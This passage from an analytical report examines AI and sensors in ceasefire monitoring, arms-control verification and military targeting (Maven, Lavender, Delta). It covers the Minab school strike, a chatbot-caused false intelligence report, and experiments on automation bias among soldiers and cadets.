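The best-known success in automated ceasefire monitoring is older than modern AI. After the 1973 war, Israel held the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route for tanks across the Sinai peninsula. In September 1975 it agreed to withdraw from them in return for American monitoring. *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998), a study for the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes the system, which began operating in February 1976. Seismic, acoustic, magnetic, strain and infrared sensors covered the approaches to the passes, and the mission monitored 620 square kilometres. When a sensor went off, an American operator used cameras or binoculars to find out why.

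The sensors went off about 200 times a day, or almost 290,000 times before the system closed in January 1980. The monitors reported 90 violations in that time. Most of the other activations came from permitted traffic or natural disturbances. *Camels not deterred by surveillance*, a 1976 press report by Torgerson, quotes an official who said the sensors could pick up the tread of camels' hooves. Missile warning has the same problem of rare events, but a false alarm in the Sinai did little harm because an operator could look out of the window and neither army was going to attack on the basis of a single sensor reading.

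The monitors gave both countries the same information. In October 1977 President Carter told Congress that they had reported some 40 minor or accidental intrusions to both sides and to the United Nations (Carter 1977, *Fourth Message to Congress Transmitting a Report on U.S. Sinai Support Mission*). A Joint Commission with representatives of all the parties dealt with the violations. Vannoni counts 67 by Israel, 2 by Egypt and 21 by unidentified aircraft or people. Israel and Egypt also each ran a listening station nearby and flew reconnaissance over their own side, so neither had to rely entirely on the Americans.

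Vannoni, who worked at a Sandia centre devoted to this kind of cooperation, considers the monitoring a major contributor to the 1979 peace treaty. But political incentives mattered at least as much. Egypt was regaining its territory in stages and had no reason to break the arrangement. Four thousand UN troops also patrolled the area. Still, the sensors addressed Israel's fear of losing early warning, and Israel might not have given up the passes without them.

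### Drones and cameras in eastern Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent a civilian monitoring mission to Ukraine in March 2014. After Russian-backed forces seized parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, the mission also began monitoring a ceasefire agreed in Minsk. According to The Loop's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, it used drones, fixed cameras, satellite images and acoustic sensors more than any earlier ceasefire mission.

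The technology helped the monitors to observe. *Human or Machine?* (2021), from ZIF, a German government-backed centre for peace operations, says it greatly reduced the risks to staff and let them see far beyond where they could travel. *Presence without Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, 2025) reports that the mission recorded more than 1.5 million ceasefire violations from 2016 to 2021, or nearly 700 a day. The rate in the Sinai was one every 16 days, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the OSCE counted individual explosions and bursts of fire. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine, and the mission ended soon afterwards.

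Armed groups and soldiers also interfered with the equipment. Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE drones damped by military units* cites an OSCE official who said that military units had stopped a drone from flying, apparently by jamming it. The mission also lost long-range drones to gunfire. The Center for Public Integrity's *The past and future of the drones that monitor ceasefires in Ukraine* describes people blinding cameras with lights and lasers, and points out that a blinded camera is a sign that something is happening nearby. This helps monitors who can send a patrol to look, but patrols were often blocked in areas outside government control.

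The mission also struggled to use the data it had. Friedrich and Mackiewicz report that it had difficulty recruiting specialists in analysing drone images. Dorn and Giardullo (2020) found that both the UN and the OSCE still needed effective systems for analysing data and better ways to share information with the warring parties. Image-recognition software could have helped with the difficulty of finding image analysts, but not much with the other problems in the table below.

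| | Sinai, 1976–80 | Eastern Ukraine, 2014–22 |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as a violation | Limits set for agreed zones | No agreed definition, and no precise line of contact |
| Access | Sensors in place at the passes | Often blocked outside government-held areas |
| Responsibility | Monitors named a side for 69 of 90 violations | Monitors did not assign blame |
| Follow-up | Joint Commission | Joint centre that Russian officers had left by 2017 |
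| Penalty for violations | Risk to a withdrawal both sides wanted | None agreed |

Experts disagree about the third row. *Ceasefire monitoring under fire* (Verjee, 2022) lists the inability to attribute responsibility among the mission's limitations, and The Loop argues that ambiguity about who broke a ceasefire encourages both sides to cheat. Others cited by Friedrich and Mackiewicz think that monitors are better at building confidence than at policing, and that assigning blame can make their work harder. The Sinai mission could name the violator without much risk because the violations were minor and neither government wanted to make an issue of them.

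Most of the difference between the two cases probably comes from what the parties wanted. Friedrich and Mackiewicz argue that Russia used the Minsk agreements to keep pressure on Ukraine and could increase the fighting whenever it chose. In that situation, better detection gives both sides a more complete record of something they already know. The argument rests partly on nine interviews with former mission staff and officials, who may be inclined to blame the mandate more than how they carried it out. But the scale of the recorded violations supports the main point. One former staff member said the number recorded "didn't matter" without a political response.

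### Watching a longer line

A new ceasefire in Ukraine would be much harder to monitor than either of these. *Enabling Peace*, a January 2026 paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), considers what technology could do. GCSP expects a line of contact of more than 1,000 km with a buffer zone 15 km wide, much of it mined. That is about 15,000 square kilometres, or 24 times the area of the Sinai system, not counting the air, the sea or the areas behind the front. No mission could deploy enough people to monitor all of this, so some automated screening of images and sensor data seems unavoidable. GCSP still recommends technology only as a complement to human monitors, and says it will strengthen compliance only if someone follows up on violations.

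Monitors can use the small vibrations that explosions send through the ground and air to detect firing deep behind the line, where they are unlikely to get access. In *Widening the ceasefire toolkit*, Dando, Egeland and Schutte argue that instruments can detect and locate artillery and missile strikes this way. They draw on real-time monitoring of the war in Ukraine by NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute. An earlier paper in *Nature*, with Dando as lead author, identified more than 1,200 explosions in three northern Ukrainian provinces between February and November 2022. These studies demonstrate the method in a war, but not yet in a ceasefire, where monitors would also have to determine who fired.

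Satellite images can show damage that ground monitors can't reach. In 2021 researchers including Hannes Mueller, whose forecasting work the previous section describes, published a method for automatically detecting destroyed buildings and tested it on Syrian cities. As in forecasting, the events are rare, so false reports of destruction can easily outnumber true ones.

False reports are more dangerous in a ceasefire than in a study of past damage. Arana-Catania, van Lier and Procter (2021), in *Machine Learning for Mediation in Armed Conflicts*, quote a UN warning that rapid reports of an unverified ceasefire violation can raise expectations of a response and contribute to escalation. Vannoni likewise argues that wrong information may do more damage than none. An automated system that sent every detection straight to both armies would give commanders less time to find out what had happened.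 Sending detections to a joint commission first would be slower, but for minor incidents the delay would probably help.

### Counting weapons

Arms control verification means checking whether states keep to agreed limits on weapons. Researchers have published a few tests of software for its main tasks, mostly using historical data.

In 2017 researchers at the University of Missouri trained an image-recognition model to find Chinese surface-to-air missile sites and applied it to about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. Analysts who checked the model's suggestions needed 42 minutes on average, compared with about 60 hours for a traditional visual search. Both methods found about 90 percent of the sites. These sites were fixed and had a recognisable layout, whereas mobile launchers, which matter more for second-strike forces, are smaller and can move under a roof.

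Software has also been useful in detecting nuclear tests. A worldwide network of seismic and other sensors monitors for underground explosions, but it mostly picks up earthquakes and noise. In 2010 Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and colleagues tested a program that calculates which set of events would best explain all the signals together. It found more real events, with fewer false ones, than the software then in use, including some that human analysts had missed. This is a favourable case because the program can be tested on thousands of earthquakes a year.

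Counting weapons against a limit requires more accuracy than finding them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty allows Red 100 launchers, and that Blue's software finds each launcher 90 percent of the time and wrongly counts about five other objects as launchers. If Red has 100 launchers, Blue will count about 95. If Red has 110, Blue will count about 104. Chance would typically move either count by about four, so a count of 100 would be weak evidence either way. Averaging four independent counts would halve that error and make cheating fairly clear. But averaging would not help if Red kept ten launchers permanently in a shed, because every count would miss them.

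Treaties have required states to make themselves easier to observe. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could each ask the other to display mobile launchers in the open for satellites to photograph. Inspectors also visited bases. Image recognition cannot replace inspections for determining which type of warhead a missile such as the DF-26 carries. A cheating state can also tailor its deception to the software, for example by building a decoy that resembles the model's training images.

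### Effects on violence

Almost no trial of AI in peace work has measured an effect on violence, and none of those described here did. The Yemen study measured only the mediators' opinions, and the Ukrainian drafts had no outcome to compare. The detection tests measured how much software can find, which matters only if it changes what people do.

There is some evidence about monitoring in general. CSIS's *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?* reports that most ceasefires suffer minor failures within 10 days and larger ones after 65 to 193 days, and that outside monitors tend to reduce large-scale violence but not minor clashes. This does not prove that the monitors caused the reduction, since governments that intend to keep a ceasefire are more likely to let monitors in.

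Monitors could run a better test along a long ceasefire line, such as the one GCSP describes, by introducing automated detection in one sector after another, in random order, and comparing the sectors. They would need a measure that did not depend on the new equipment, such as casualties or how often one side fired back after an incident, because better sensors would record more violations even if the shooting stayed the same.

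## Systems observed in war

Armies at war use analysis software mostly to find and choose targets, and they use it on a much larger scale than mediators and ceasefire monitors do. The best-documented systems are the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Ukraine's Delta. Their owners have published almost no error rates. Most public knowledge comes from commanders who praise the systems, companies that sell them and unnamed officers who describe what went wrong.

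### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, when its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the system in detail, drawing on public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. In 2024 the system took in data from 179 sources for US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East.

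Maven puts this data on one map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target in satellite or drone images, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The user can then ask for a ranked list of aircraft or weapons that could hit the target, compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. The software also passes requests up the chain of command for approval, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024).

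Much of the time Maven saves may be time that staff once spent collecting data rather than judging it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said staff used to move each detection by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who first ran the project, said analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Taken literally, his figures mean software that only gathered the data would let analysts do the same work about 33 times as fast, with no less time for analysis. Commanders decide whether analysts use the saved time to think longer about each target or to handle more targets.

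Palantir has since added language models to Maven. The system was using Anthropic's Claude when the Iran war began, although the company and the Pentagon were disputing limits on the model's military uses. A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that the models could find patterns in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and suggest courses of action. An unnamed official told her that they made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Neither cited a published test. Interpreting intent is the most important of these functions in a crisis, and SIPRI considers AI poor at it.

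CSIS says Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but it gives no error rates. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers also noticed that one algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and asked the developers to improve it. The current version may be much better.

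The best-known figure on efficiency also comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. In its Scarlet Dragon exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco bases this on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors who helped develop the system, and does not publish the measure of performance. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell faced an enemy who could hide and shoot back. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the study for a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but the study compares staff numbers.

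Army leaders hope that firing units will one day make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to fire. A 20-person cell working at that rate would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. The Pentagon has spread Maven well beyond targeting cells, and in September 2026 an official said it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

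### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army has used several AI programs in Gaza since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to Arab News, they search surveillance feeds, communications data and existing databases, and propose targets, munitions and strike schedules. Gospel proposes buildings and other infrastructure as targets, and Lavender proposes people. NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI* cites a Guardian report that Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets.

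Arab News reports that Israeli analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, gave the same figures in a 2023 interview, so they are at least semi-official. The increase is about 730-fold, but it compares ordinary years with days of heavy fighting, when information arrives faster and commanders want more targets. The figures also don't show how many of the targets were correct.

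Accounts differ on how carefully officers checked Lavender's suggestions. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the officers said that the check was often only to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army knew that roughly one suggestion in ten was wrong. The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom it could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

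Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 investigation by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, think the account of decisions within seconds was probably incorrect. They attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. This explanation would largely shift the problem from hasty review to the choice of threshold. A commander who lowers the score at which a person becomes a potential target will get more wrong names, just as a lower threshold would send Blue's analysts more fishing boats. Even a careful reviewer may not catch those errors if they see only the same intelligence as the system.

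The army did not need to rush the reviews because of the number of names. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 in about 206 hours, and 35 officers spending 20 minutes on each, working 12 hours a day, could review them in a month. If officers did make such short checks, they resulted from choices about staff and priorities. The army could settle much of the dispute by publishing records of when officers opened and approved each suggestion, but it does not appear to have done so.

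### Delta

Ukraine's Delta is a shared digital map of the war that volunteers and the defence ministry developed. It combines drone video, satellite images and reports from troops and civilians to show where Russian forces are. Kahn and colleagues list it with two other Ukrainian programs, GIS Arta and Kropyva, which also combine battlefield data and make recommendations. Commanders in the field decide what to attack.

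Yuriy Myronenko, a former Ukrainian deputy defence minister, told the BBC that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front every month, identified targets and put them on a map, Arab News reports. That is more than 1,600 a day, far more than a small staff could watch, but the figure doesn't show how many of the targets were real. Public claims about Delta come mainly from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons both to impress foreign donors and to hide its weaknesses from Russia. Journalists have examined Delta much less closely than they have examined Lavender.

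US forces also tested Maven in Ukraine. An American general called the war the project's "laboratory", according to a 2024 New York Times report that NDTV cites. But the Americans deliberately withheld some of the system's capabilities, including the delivery of precise targeting data, probably at least partly because they feared a direct conflict with Russia.

### Speed and volume in the Iran war

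The first large test of Maven began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. CSIS calls that number of targets ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not give the earlier figure. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 within a month, or more than 400 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven identified the most important targets and helped to choose the weapons.

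| Task | Before | With AI tools | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified military processes | Hours, sometimes days | Seconds | CENTCOM's commander, in public |
| Preparing lists of proposed targets | Hours | Several minutes | Unnamed officials who took part in a Pentagon inquiry |
| Summarising the past 24 hours for the US transport command | Hours, for four or five people | About 15 seconds | An official of that command |
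| Running a cell for urgent targets | Over 2,000 staff, in war | About 20 staff, in exercises | Interviews by Probasco |

The first claim comes from Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He also said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. It is unclear from his statement whether the seconds refer to collecting data before a decision or to making the decision itself. If commanders still spent several minutes or hours deciding, the faster collection may have done no harm.

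The transport command's summary is the closest of the four to the page that Blue's head of government receives. Another of the command's tools picked out State Department cables about bases and overflight rights. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) notes that all of this rests on one official's interview and that no one has independently checked the time saved. The official also did not say how often a summary left out something important.

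The number of strikes is also a poor measure of the software's contribution. An air force needs aircraft, missiles and fuel to hit 1,000 targets in a day, and many of the first day's targets were already in American databases. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the pace after three weeks was 300 to 500 targets a day, and that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

### The school in Minab

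The first day's targets included a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, where two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Most public information about the cause comes from officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's report as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

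The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the US targeting data still classified it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The old classification therefore went into Maven, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

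Three things made it less likely that anyone would catch the mistake. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, an expectation the officials could not explain. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90 percent, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site, though it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts.

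Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Former military officials also blamed people, not AI, and pointed to the outdated data that staff had fed into Maven, according to Military Times. These accounts are fairly consistent. The record was wrong before any AI used it, and Maven processed it much faster than a large staff would have. If the officials are right, the software contributed mainly because some people believed it had done a check that it had not. That comes close to automation bias, since ordinary satellite images would have shown the error. As with the Norwegian rocket in 1995, the necessary information was already on file but never reached the people who needed it.

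The US government has not confirmed any of this. The Pentagon says that its investigation continues, although the officials described it as all but complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay publication until after the elections. The elections were on 3 November, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

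After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to reject it. One person familiar with the work said these have already caught some anomalies. That is weak evidence, but it suggests the same software could help an army hold back. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

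### Whether speed widened or shortened the wars

Cooper told the Senate in May that his forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days, according to the War Department. A ceasefire in April ended the main campaign. It is unclear whether Maven made the campaign faster, since a US-led coalition without similar software drove Iraq out of Kuwait in about six weeks in 1991.

The conflict also continued after the ceasefire. American forces have blockaded Iranian ports and carried out smaller strikes, and Iran attacked Bahrain three times in less than a week in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026). Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) reports that Iran claimed in early December that another tanker had struck a mine in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment,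 told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Targeting software can produce targets, but it cannot predict whether Iran will accept a president's terms after the next thousand strikes.

Fast analysis might lengthen some wars. An air force that has run out of targets has a reason to stop, and software that proposes 100 a day could remove that reason. The evidence for this is mixed. The fighting in Gaza lasted much longer than Israel's earlier campaigns there, but the hostages, Israeli politics and Hamas's survival would explain much of that without any software. Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. The large campaign did not resume that summer, but the United States did not settle the conflict either.

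Speed may also have mattered before the war began. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said planners had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. In this situation, Blue's own targeting software makes a first strike look more attractive. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and no public evidence shows that Maven affected President Trump's decision to attack. He may have ordered the war for other reasons and used whatever tools were available.

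Wars that have already begun are better evidence of how AI affects the pace of fighting than of how it affects the decision to start a war. If analysis software ever persuaded a leader that a rival was not about to attack, journalists had no war to investigate, and the government probably kept the episode secret. Hamas and Iran had nothing comparable to Maven, so their wars cannot show what happens when two well-equipped rivals both use such systems to act faster. Russia and Ukraine both use AI to select targets, but they were already fighting each other when most of these tools arrived.

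### A false report about a Chinese ship

One incident from 2026 involved two nuclear powers that were not at war. That spring, during the Iran war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to act on the report, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN investigation by Lillis and Cohen (2026). Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely. They found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, Ynet's summary of the CNN story.

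An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined open sources with intercepted communications from government databases and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard format of an intelligence report. The report looked familiar to the officers who received it and drew on both public and secret information. They could easily have thought that two sources agreed, although a single program had connected them. Unlike the random numbers of June 1980, the report was coherent, and everyone received the same version.

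CNN did not name its sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source said that the report "almost started a war", but China might have answered a boarding with only a protest. The boarding would still have been a miscalculation, and a forceful Chinese response would have turned it into inadvertent escalation.

People stopped the operation, which they had time to do because ships are slow. A similar report about a missile launcher would have left them much less time. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several officials told CNN the US government has no single standard for verifying what AI tools produce. Some also said that the tools put analysts under pressure to deliver intelligence faster, which leaves less time for the kind of check that kept American forces off the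 ship.

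## Experiments on individuals given a machine's advice

It will probably never be clear whether CENTCOM's staff would have checked the school more carefully before the Minab strike if a colleague had compiled the list by hand, or whether officers would have doubted the report about the Chinese ship sooner if they had known that a chatbot wrote it. Researchers can make this kind of comparison in an experiment, because they control both the advice and who appears to give it.

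### The basic design

In a typical experiment, a person makes a judgement, sees advice that may be wrong, and then keeps or changes the answer. The researcher knows the right answer and can score the result. Abandoning a right answer because of a machine's wrong advice counts as automation bias, and keeping a wrong answer despite its correct advice counts as algorithm aversion. The researcher can also tell some participants that the advice came from a human analyst, which shows whether people are responding to the machine or to advice in general.

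*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment of this kind with a military task. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. They had to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They first completed five practice rounds with no time limit and were told whether they were right. They then completed ten real rounds, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features hidden. The last five rounds were harder than the first five.

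After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right. In about one round in nine, participants learned instead that their team could not reach them, and their first answer was final.

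People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. The description of the adviser made little difference. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points, whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst. People switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human. When the adviser was still being tested, they were more willing to follow the algorithm than the human.

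Participants' background made more difference. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, their experience of using it and how much they had heard about it into one index. With other factors held constant, people at the bottom of the index switched their answers to follow the algorithm in about 20 percent of rounds. The rate rose to 25 percent in the middle of the index and fell to 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are more selective. If they are right, a one-day introductory course could make officers more likely to defer to software.

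There are two reasons for caution about the curve. Very few people were near the top of it, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. Also, switching was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was right about half the time and a person who switched might have been correcting an error. A separate analysis of people who had done badly in practice is more informative because it examines whether their switches were for the better. Among those with little AI background, about half of the switches were, which is roughly what would be expected from people who guessed at first and then always followed the advice. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 percent were.

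### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
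| Changed answer, as reported in the comparison by type of advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Automation bias, easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Algorithm aversion, easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper reports two pairs of switching rates. The 14 and 23 percent come from its summary statistics and cover the rounds in which people received advice. The 6.5 and 11.6 percent come from a later comparison of responses to humans and algorithms. The paper does not explain why the second pair is about half the first. In both pairs, the cadets switched roughly 60 percent as often as the public.

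The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. By the second measure, they switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it had not, whether it was a human or an algorithm. The public switched about equally often with or without the testing. Responding to evidence of testing is sensible, even though the "tested" advisers in this experiment were wrong as often as the others.

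Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the public in 9 percent. These shares are low partly because the advice was right in about half the rounds, which left no room for automation bias. In a further analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

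The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. The paper concludes from them that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. But the analysis seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the algorithm only repeated the cadet's own answer. Cadets received AI advice in about 1,040 rounds, of which about 520 were easier ones, and the analysis covers 516. The paper counts people as following advice only if they switched answers. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the algorithm agree and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms. Such rounds were probably common, since cadets were right 77 percent of the time in practice. The true rate of algorithm aversion could be much lower than 44 percent.

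The finding that cadets showed less automation bias is better supported, but training may not be the cause. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. The academy selects its students, and the 236 of 529 who took part volunteered for a small amount of course credit. They also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The public's practice score of 52 percent is barely better than guessing between two options, which suggests that some of them had not understood the task or were not trying. The paper's statistical model adjusts for practice scores and AI background, and the gap between cadets and the public remains. But AI background had no significant effect on automation bias in that model, so the academy's AI teaching may not have protected the cadets. General military training, motivation and selection could each explain the gap, and Kahn and colleagues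 accept that their design cannot prove that training caused it.

A better test would teach a randomly chosen half of a group of cadets to check a machine's advice, then give all of them the aircraft task. It would be inexpensive and would show whether a short course has the effect that the beginner's curve predicts.

### A replica of a targeting system

The aircraft task is artificial, and cadets have not yet commanded anyone. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, comes closer to real decisions. According to the abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, the researchers built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion",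 especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) evidently describes the same work, which Shereshevsky did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. When they gave participants more detailed information, the gap between the two groups disappeared. The abstract reports only that explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

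This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's, but weaker evidence about mistakes. If 60 percent of participants approve a strike when an officer recommends it and 50 percent when software does, the software is less persuasive, but both groups may be approving too many strikes or too few. Showing that participants are averse to the software, in the sense of rejecting its correct advice, would require knowing which strikes were justified.

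The finding also seems to conflict with the hasty checks of Lavender's suggestions that unnamed Israeli officers described. Both could be accurate. Participants in an experiment know that researchers are watching, and they have no queue of other targets and no commander who has already decided what error rate to accept. Experiments on individuals also can't detect errors caused by an army's procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army instructs its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, bad strikes will follow even if no individual is biased.

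### Whether explanations help

The disappearance of the gap in the Israeli study is an argument for software that explains itself only if the explanations help people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. In an invented example, participants who see no explanations approve 50 percent of the correct targets and 30 percent of the wrong ones. If explanations raise the first figure to 70 percent and lower the second to 10, they have improved judgement. If they raise the figures to 70 and 50, they have only made the software more persuasive. Overall approval rises in both cases as long as most of the targets are correct.

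In a controlled study by National Intelligence University (2023), experienced professionals were more accurate when they worked with AI that gave more explainable recommendations. But participants who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Those who considered themselves non-experts were significantly more likely to accept the AI's recommendations when the AI presented its recommendations differently each time, although changing the presentation does not make a recommendation more likely to be correct.

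Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research on automation bias which found that the most effective designs make users think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A list of the intercepts and images behind a recommendation is therefore probably more useful than a fluent paragraph justifying it, because the reader can check the images. Such a check exposed the false report about the Chinese ship.

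### Shooting at a man with a camera

In all the experiments so far, participants received advice as a separate message. Some battlefield software instead draws labels onto the video a soldier is watching. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested such labels in August and September 2024 on 81 cadets and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy.

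Each participant played a gunner operating a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which an unknown person approached or walked past a friendly soldier. The person carried a weapon in some clips and a phone or camera in others. Participants could shoot by clicking the mouse, but their orders allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, some had accurate labels like those image-recognition software would add, and some had wrong ones.

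The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong, although participants had much room to improve. In the series of clips with a rifle or a camera, the object had a very large effect on whether they decided correctly. The paper reports estimates from a model of yes-or-no choices. Read in the usual way, these imply that in the clearer footage participants decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the person held a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when he held a camera, so they shot the man with the camera in roughly seven clips out of ten. In the lower-resolution footage, they decided correctly about the camera only about 14 percent of the time.

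Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants discounted the labels because the instructions had warned that they could be wrong. They also think people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. Another possibility is that participants were too busy watching the person to read the text beside him. With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also estimated one average effect of the labels across all clips in a series, so it would not clearly show whether accurate labels helped with cameras but not with rifles.

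If the result holds, it weakens the idea that AI will protect civilians by pointing out that they are unarmed, because an accurate label can't help if the gunner doesn't look at it. It is also a counterexample to the common assumption that automation bias is the main danger. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical writers repeat this assumption so often that it may become conventional wisdom without evidence.

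### What senior officers say they trust

Some students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges will soon advise presidents, unlike cadets and gunners. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at these colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55. The officers were asked to imagine a large war against a peer adversary in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Each then rated nine versions of the technology on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust.

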